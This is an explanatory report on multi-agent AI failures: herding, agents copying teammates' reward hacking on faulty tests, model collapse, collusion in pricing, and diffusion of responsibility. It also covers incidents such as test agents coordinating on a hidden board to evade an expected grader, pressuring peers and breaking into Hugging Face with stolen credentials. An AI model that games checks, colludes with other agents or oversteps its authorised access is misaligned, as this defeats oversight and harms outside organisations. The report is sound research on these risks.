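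High agreement is weak evidence of imitation, because four copies of a consistent model will often agree about an application even if none of them sees the others' answers. Hashemi and colleagues could subtract this kind of agreement because they had an independent world. Bajaj and colleagues could have compared agreement in the chain with agreement among the separate votes in their parallel arrangement, but they don't report this comparison. They also don't explain how they counted errors, and a model that makes fewer errors leaves later agents fewer to correct.

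The paper's figures for the large model are also hard to reconcile. The first agent in a chain has seen only the application, so if later agents agree with it 99.9% of the time, the final approval rate must be almost the same as the first agent's rate when it works alone. The 21-point range would then come from the roles' different instructions, with the risk manager being stricter than the data scientist. But the paper states that the roles' approval rates are much closer together when each works alone, and attributes the range to interaction.

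The two experiments also expose agents to different kinds of influence. Hashemi and colleagues showed agents a number, while Bajaj and colleagues showed them written arguments, which a stronger model may write more persuasively. A chain of four agents runs only once, whereas the song counts built up over hundreds of turns. A larger model is also not necessarily more capable. The 70-billion-parameter model was an older Llama without the reasoning training that separated the best performers from the rest in the song experiment.

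The two experiments' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In both, stronger models produced outcomes that depended less on arbitrary circumstances, such as which agents went first. Neither experiment found that stronger models reliably corrected a bad start. A company can therefore expect herding to start less often with a stronger model, but it can't rely on the model to stop herding that has already begun.

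### Copying a teammate's cheating

Agents can also copy behavior that their instructions forbid. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Its 17 experiments gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. In a simplified version, the problem asks for a program that adds two numbers, but a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. A cheating agent writes a program that adds normally but returns 5 for that input.

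The instructions banned this and told agents to report any problem they could not solve honestly. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. The main model was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results from several experiments with slightly different set-ups.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
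|---|---|
| Nobody else's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with no warning | 76% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus one teammate's warning | 15% |
| An unmarked cheat, plus two warnings | 3% |

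Agents seem to treat acceptance partly as permission to cheat. When agents saw no cheat to copy but were told that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 when they weren't told this. A visible cheat also shows other agents how to cheat, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where the next agent could read it.

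Warnings worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent warned them about a cheat the system had not marked as accepted, and 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. This differs from diffusion of responsibility, in which agents neglect a check because they expect others to do it. With the accepted cheat, most agents cheated even though another agent had warned them.

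Vaid tested whether cheating could spread through a large group by building networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' previous code, but not whether that code had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, so the spread depended on the task as well as the network.

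Copying also depended on the model. After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That may not hold for every Claude model or every task. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

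After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often cheating begins in real teams. But they do mean that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

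### When models train on model output

Unlike the loops described so far, a slower one changes the models themselves. Models write text, people publish it, and developers collect it to train later models.

A simple calculation shows how models that learn from each other's output can lose variety. Suppose a model learns only the average and variance of people's heights from a sample of 100 people. It then generates 100 heights, a second model learns from those, and so on. A sample always lies slightly closer to its own average than to the true one, so each model underestimates the variance by 1% on average. Very tall and very short heights disappear first, and after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

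In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on human writing, trained the next on its output and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation, an effect they called model collapse. When they kept a random tenth of the original human data in every round of training, the damage was minor.

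Keeping all the earlier data works better still, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued the same year in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In the heights example, if each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds an equally large random error to the estimated average, and after 100 generations the variance of the total error is 100 times that of the first. If each new batch is added to the earlier data instead, the second batch is only half of the data, the third is a third, and so on. The variance then grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64 times the variance of the first error.

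Keeping all the data protects much better against random errors than against consistent ones. If every model exaggerates height by one centimetre, replacing the data each generation produces an exaggeration of 99 centimetres after 100 generations. Keeping all the data reduces the exaggeration to about four centimetres, but it continues to grow slowly.

Developers often filter what models produce before training on it, for example by keeping only code that passes its tests. This is one reason models have continued to improve while training on more and more generated text. But this filtering depends on the tests being right. In Vaid's problems, every correct program failed the tests, so such a filter would have thrown away all the honest solutions and kept the cheats. Vaid notes that it is still an open question whether training on these cheats would make later models cheat more generally.

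## Agents with conflicting goals or shared duties

Whether a group of agents fails can depend on how their goals relate. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three such failures. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

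All three could happen to the shops that need fans. If one chain runs two purchasing agents and each leaves the order to the other, the chain gets no fans (miscoordination). If two rival chains' agents race to reserve stock and both take far more fans than they need, both chains pay for fans they can't sell (conflict). If two suppliers' sales agents learn not to undercut each other, every shop pays too much (collusion).

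### How faithful service can leave everyone worse off

Suppose four research groups share a computer cluster overnight, and each has an agent that submits either 10 or 20 jobs. Every job slows the others down, so each job is worth $10 minus 10 cents for every job on the cluster. If all four agents submit 10, there are 40 jobs worth $6 each, and each group earns $60. If one agent submits 20 instead, there are 50 jobs worth $5 each. Its group then earns $100, and the other groups earn $50 each.

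| How many of the other three agents submit 20 jobs | Group's earnings if its agent submits 10 | Group's earnings if its agent submits 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $100 |
| One | $50 | $80 |
| Two | $40 | $60 |
| All three | $30 | $40 |

Each agent earns more for its own group by submitting 20 jobs, whatever the other agents do. So all four submit 20, and each group earns $40 instead of $60.

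No agent has made a mistake or disobeyed anyone. An agent that held back would cost its own group between $10 and $40, so making the agents more faithful to their groups wouldn't help. Hammond and colleagues argue more generally that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. Testing one agent on an empty cluster would not reveal the problem either, and would favour the agent that submits 20 jobs, which would earn $160 there instead of $90.

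The cluster's owner could make all four groups better off by limiting each to 10 jobs. A promise among the agents to keep to that limit would be weaker, because each would still gain by breaking it. But agents that share the cluster every night can respond to a broken promise the next night, which gives them a reason to keep it.

Groups can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports this happening even when the agents have evidence that the resource has grown.

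Conflict can be much sharper when users' instructions leave no room for compromise. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. According to the news report *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and even disabled rival accounts. Because all three had the same training, the conflict came from their instructions.

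### One agent for everyone or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings to measure how much worse separate agents do when compromise is possible. In each, it compared a single agent that served all the users with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.

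| Setting | What the users share | What the researchers measured | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab | An overnight budget for using AI | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | Value of finished fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
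| Personal assistants | A group food order or trip | One user's specific request honoured | About twice as often as the team | |

The research lab most resembles the cluster example. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), but a budget of only 100 million. An even split would give each job about 35% of what it needs, so somebody has to decide which jobs to drop. Teams of Opus 5 agents that could not message each other achieved only 7% of the best possible value.

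Selfishness explains only part of these losses, because many agents in large teams never acted. As lab teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol, and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. In other cases, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so a high total score can hide harm to the users whose jobs were cancelled or shrunk.

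The personal assistants often acted too early. In a typical scenario, one member of a group asks for only a side dish. In at least 94% of runs, someone sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with about 46% when they reran them unchanged.

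In the clinic, messaging sometimes made results worse. Opus 5 agents had an 81% success rate when they could not message each other, compared with 69.5% in matched runs when they could. Agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes. Many patients missed their deadline because an agent would not move a routine appointment. New instructions told agents to book urgent patients the same day, finish booking before ending the call, and act on information from relatives. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The single agent did not have the new instructions, so the comparison is uneven, but the result shows that separate agents can do well.

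In the lab, teams did better with a leader, an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to rank everyone's jobs by value. With a leader, teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not. The researchers built these scenarios to create competition for resources, so the performance gaps are not estimates of how often real users' agents interfere with each other.

### What a shared agent costs

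In the cluster example, a single agent acting for all four groups could submit 10 jobs for each, which would raise their total earnings from $160 to $240. It could raise the total to $250 by submitting 20 jobs for one group and 10 for each of the others. The favoured group would then earn $100 and the others $50 each, $10 less than under equal treatment. A shared agent therefore can't act solely in one user's interest and needs a rule for weighing users' interests against each other.

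Paliskara and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assigning every lab job a value. The agents had to infer the priorities from deadlines and consequences. They were scored as if one ranking were correct, though real researchers would probably argue about whose job matters most.

Users must also tell a shared agent things they might want to keep from each other, such as the most they would pay for a room. Its mistakes can affect all of them, as a coordinator's did in the experiments with planted errors. The study mostly scores results for the group, so it doesn't measure the loss of privacy or the users' dependence on one agent. In many settings, nobody is in a position to appoint a shared agent, as when two strangers with no common manager have agents that are trying to book the same appointment.

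### When safety is nobody's task

Agents that share a goal can still neglect part of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running on the same Claude model. The main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

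No program could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. This let the researchers see which goal the agents sacrificed. They used the single agent's choice as the standard for good behaviour.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the second task, a news recommender that had to balance misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another, or that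 a more capable model will have a smaller gap.

The researchers also had agents write ten kinds of consulting proposal, including some for ethically dubious clients. An AI judge rated proposals from teams running Opus 4.1 as clearly less ethical than those from a single agent. The gap was smaller for most of the newer models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The manager gave each coder one part of the program, so no agent was specifically responsible for checking the whole. A coder that noticed missed sepsis cases might ignore them or leave them to another agent. To measure this, the researchers had another model read each run's records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it.

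Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for the three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, so the behaviours explained 84% of the gap. On the recommender, they explained 16%, which was not statistically significant.

Neither percentage measures cause and effect, because the researchers randomly assigned each run to a team or a single agent but couldn't assign the behaviours. Something else about a run, such as a more cautious initial plan, could lead to both more testing and a safer program. Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible main cause of the sepsis gap, but most of the recommender gap must have another explanation.

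The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points on each task's safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

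The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a list of requirements that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It barely changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making each coder more cautious. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

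A higher safety score is not always better, because achieving it costs money. A program that treated everyone would catch every sepsis case, but at $4,000 per patient. The recommender could not meet its safety goal with a full list of 50 articles. The goal allowed 5% misinformation, but only 45 of the test articles were not misinformation, so any full list contained at least 10%. All five models came from Anthropic, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

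### A town where wages and prices barely moved

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) looked for a failure on a larger scale in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* They put 100 LLM agents in a simulation of a lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and those who owned businesses could set prices and pay wages. The software tracked every rupee. The paper describes a twelvefold "shock" in demand, but its main figures compare separate runs, some with a steady 0.5 tourists arriving per hour and others with six.

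With twelve times as many tourists, business revenue was 4.62 times as high. About 50% more businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 3% higher, which could be chance, so wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices, regardless of how many tourists came.

The extra money stayed with the businesses. Their revenue rose by about 1.05 million rupees, almost exactly the increase in tourists' spending, so residents bought no more than before. The researchers also gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Thirteen simulated days later, about 97% of the money was still unspent. Measured by their purchases, the agents had spent about 4% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

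Prices and wages normally help people coordinate without talking to each other. During the heatwave, for example, a higher price for fans would have led some shops to order fewer, leaving more for the rest. If agents rarely change prices, a shortage can last until the stock runs out.

The simulation is weak evidence that agents would run a real town this way. Menu prices were set at the start, and nothing prompted the owners to reconsider them. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of roughly 28,000 actions. The runs behind these figures lasted two simulated weeks, and few real cafés would raise wages that quickly either. The results also depended heavily on the choice of model, and replacing one small model with another changed every outcome the researchers measured. The researchers suggested, but did not try, reminding owners that they can raise wages, which would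 be an easy test of whether the problem is mere neglect.

### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Agents that only set prices attend to them much more closely, which can create the opposite problem. Suppose two sellers each earn $10 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns $18 that day, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn $6 a day from then on. The seller that undercut therefore gains $8 once and loses $4 on every later day.

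Whether this is worthwhile depends on the seller's patience. If a seller values each day's profit at a fraction δ of the previous day's, keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 18 + 6δ/(1 − δ). The high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) = 2/3

Economists call this tacit collusion because the threat of a price war keeps prices high without any agreement. Fast software strengthens the threat. If the rival responds after an hour instead of a day, the gain from undercutting falls from $8 to about 33 cents.

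In 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* reported that simple trial-and-error programs using a method called Q-learning could learn to keep prices high in a simulated market without communicating. The programs punished price cuts for a while and then gradually returned to high prices.

### What happened at German petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied these stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked how often each station changed its prices and how it responded to rivals, oil prices and the weather. If at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks, they assumed that the station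 had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain the method in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit. To reduce this problem, the team approximated the head office's decision to support the software with the share of the brand's stations that had adopted it.

Clark and Ershov put the resulting rise in profit margins at about 15%. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not simply predict demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted the software, and did not rise if only some did. For a station that makes 10 cents a litre, a 40% rise in margin is 4 cents, much less than a 40% rise in price. Where every station had adopted the software,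 they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier working paper by Assad and others put the average rise at 9%, and at 28% where both stations in a two-station market had adopted the software. The researchers don't know which software each station used. If rivals all bought the same product, it could coordinate their prices by pooling their data, much as a single agent could limit all four research groups on the cluster. Clark and Ershov note that in most countries a company can legally adopt such software on its own, even if prices rise as a result.

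### Pricing experiments with language models

The software at the petrol stations was not based on LLMs. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested LLMs in a simulated market with two sellers. Each seller had a GPT-4 agent that set a price in each of 300 rounds and saw the rival's past prices. The agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program.

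Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. When the instructions stressed profit again, the sellers' combined profit came close to what a monopolist would earn. When they instead added that a lower price usually sells more, prices were considerably lower. Agents given the first version also stated this fact when asked, so the reminder seems to have changed what they focused on. A shop owner's innocently worded instructions could therefore raise customers' prices.

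To find out why the agents kept prices high, the team replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Those agents then set higher prices, so worry about price wars was at least part of the cause. The paper's August 2026 revision reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

Agents can also collude openly if they have a way to talk. The forum post *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes agents that used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices, though nobody had told them to. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in teams that were supposed to cooperate often planned in writing to collude against the group but then didn't act on the plan. An investigator would therefore need to check the agents' prices as well as their messages.

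### Does simulated collusion carry over to real markets?

Critics of simulated collusion used to object that Q-learning programs need long, costly training and that competitors can easily exploit them. LLMs avoid the training problem because they can start setting prices immediately. A newer objection is that most experiments use two nearly identical sellers. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

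| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that ignores future profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
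| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between sellers weakened collusion, as did adding a fourth and fifth seller. But using models of different sizes made almost no difference to the final price, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues also report that high prices survived in their market when the sellers used different pricing agents, so diversity is not a dependable safeguard. Many rivals may also use the same model, since most get their models from a few companies. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses in theory how a shared model can make collusion between two sellers easier.

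The way a seller sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where collusion should be especially hard because the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every sale. Ordinary learning programs usually ended up near the competitive price. LLM agents could keep prices high if they set a new price every round and had the full record of both sellers' prices. They moved towards the competitive price if they received only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds or so. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. When the researchers paired different set-ups, one agent sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost.

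These results make collusion between LLM sellers plausible in markets with two or three similar sellers, and much less likely in crowded ones. The experiments leave out new competitors, which high prices would attract in many real markets. Keppo and colleagues note that LLM pricing is too recent to have produced large-scale public data. Fish and colleagues report that a prominent law firm has advised companies to disclose nothing about their pricing algorithms, in case regulators treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. Such data may therefore be slow to arrive.

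## Incidents in deployed systems

LLM applications have already been involved in several large incidents outside simulations. For each one, it helps to ask how much harm would have occurred if the applications had had no contact with one another. Their interaction caused the harm if there would have been none, made it worse if there would have been less, and accompanied it without adding to it if there would have been just as much.

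| Incident | Harm | Role of interaction between LLM applications |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents broke into an outside company's systems | Caused the joint attack, though many agents were already trying to cheat alone |
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | Criminals stole passwords and access keys | Merely accompanied it |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok outages, September 2026 | Three rival services failed in the same few hours | Unknown, but may have made it worse |
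| Amazon Web Services outage, October 2025 | Thousands of organisations' services failed | Merely accompanied it |

### How agents under test came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 began exchanging messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

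In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, though the test's developers did not intend that. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and one of them posted a request for help on what became a shared message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

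Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would check the record of each run and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. Agents passed the mistaken belief on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

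The group soon divided the work. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents also claimed ownership of shared files and let others put a "hold" on a change or veto it. These rules did not always work. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. After another agent accidentally posted under the wrong name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them.

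Some experiments needed an agent willing to fail its task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressured them heavily. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this as agents sacrificing their own. The sacrifice was often smaller than that description suggests, because many volunteers believed the imaginary check had already ruined their chances. One agent that still had a very large budget agreed to end its run early, reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

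The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records that explained how the grader worked. Participation among the agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

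| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but very few held back. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen login details but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

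Interaction between the agents caused the joint attack. One agent asked the board for access to a restricted dataset, a second found login details and later a way in, and a third gained deeper access and started coordinating the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents probably could not have reached alone. The agents' willingness to cheat did not come from interaction, and it led many of them to the board in the first place. It is also unclear how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents had found no general way to fool the grader by 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

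The message counts are more reliable than the findings about motives. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could not rule out that it lied to them.

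### Why this was not ordinary use

Several features of the test made an attack more likely than in an ordinary deployment. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software and had switched off filters that would probably have blocked many of their actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and the size of the test gave them thousands of potential partners, some of which ran for days. A company with a handful of customer-service agents has none of these conditions, so the number of attackers is very weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use will work together on an attack.

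But the victim was a real company, and the other 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product. The message board was also not the only one of its kind. OpenAI said in a talk after the attack that agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May, and Wijk and colleagues point to reports of similar boards among other companies' agents.

OpenAI also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage inside the company. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests and moved to a clean system, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again within a day. Perrow would not count an accident as a system accident if the operator had ignored a warning, but OpenAI acted on this one. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI should have done more.

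### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a software library that lets an application send requests to models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python software. These versions stole passwords and access keys from any computer that installed them.

The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that the company's build system automatically downloaded the latest version of Trivy, which attackers had already tampered with. The build system also kept LiteLLM's long-lived publishing keys where Trivy could read them, so the attackers could take the keys and publish under LiteLLM's name. Keys stolen in one break-in could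 be used in the next. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March, through other programming tools, to LiteLLM and then to a package called telnyx on 27 March.

The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours and 32 minutes, from upload to quarantine, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time down into 1 hour 19 minutes before the first report and 1 hour 12 minutes after it.

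People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 260,000 times over that period, so 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version. Pinning, which tells the installer to use one fixed version, protected the rest. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run package was not affected because it pinned its components. Some system owners had never chosen LiteLLM, which came bundled with an agent framework or another tool they used.

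Victims are harder to count, since one automated system may download the same library many times a day. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found an archive of stolen material linked to 2,488 business domains. The archive held 433,909 files, 118,829 of them from automated build systems. A second firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed 434,000 build pipelines. This estimate appears to be the total file count rounded up, which would make it several times too high. Some of the files may also have come from other break-ins in the same campaign.

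This was a conventional software attack. It would have done the same damage even if the applications had never exchanged a message, so it was a correlated failure caused by a shared component. Using a second model supplier would not have helped. LiteLLM makes it easier to switch between suppliers, so some companies probably installed it to depend less on any one of them.

### When the backup fails too

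On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites Anthropic's status page, which shows a Claude incident from 13:26 to 16:23 UTC. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (Monitor, 2026) reports the first complaints about Grok at 13:45, the start of ChatGPT's trouble at 14:43 and a full recovery at 16:55. None of these accounts gives the number of applications that failed as a result.

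Switching to a rival was therefore a poor backup that day, though switching to another model from the same company sometimes worked better. According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet model kept running while its larger Opus model returned errors, and many sessions already open continued.

By the next day, none of the three companies had published a cause, although Anthropic had identified the cause of its own outage within 15 minutes. One possibility is a fault in a cloud or network service that all three use. Another is that users of the first service to fail moved to the others and overloaded them. The order of the failures fits this second explanation but doesn't prove it. For example, if two equally large suppliers each run at 70% of capacity and one fails, moving half its traffic to the other would push the second to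 105% of its capacity, and it would fail too. Many applications can make this switch automatically, so a precaution that makes sense for each owner could spread an outage.

Coincidence is also more plausible than it sounds. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports on user complaints analysed by Ookla, which monitors internet services. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude had 39 days with more than ten times its usual number of complaints, and ChatGPT had two. If those days fell independently, the two services would share about 0.9 such days a quarter on average (39 × 2 ÷ 90). An overlap within the same few hours is much less likely, especially with Grok failing as well. Ookla also defined "usual" as the median for January 2025 to April 2026, so a fast-growing service would reach the threshold more easily towards the end of that period.

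The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, was longer and better documented. It began on 19 October 2025 and lasted 15 hours and 32 minutes, by Amazon's account. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* also cites more than 17 million complaints to Ookla about services from 3,500 organisations. A bug in software that manages the internet addresses of an Amazon database caused the failure, which spread through other AWS systems that relied on the database.

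Some backups failed because they depended on the system they were meant to replace. Akamai, which sells competing services, describes emergency procedures that required engineers to switch over using AWS controls that were also down. Spreading an application across several data centres in the same region did not help either. Keeping copies in other regions worked much better, and *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that a version of the database that does this was almost unaffected. The failure spread between ordinary programs inside Amazon, and LLM applications that depended on them would have stopped too.

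### Accidents between different organisations' agents

None of these incidents resembles the frozen bank account in the fan example, where agents from different organisations caused harm by accident. OpenAI's agents harmed another organisation, but they broke in deliberately and did not target another agent. The textbook price spiral and the 2010 flash crash involved different owners' programs, but those programs followed fixed rules.

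A lack of recorded accidents could have several explanations, which a simple product keeps apart:

Expected number of recorded accidents = N × p × r × k

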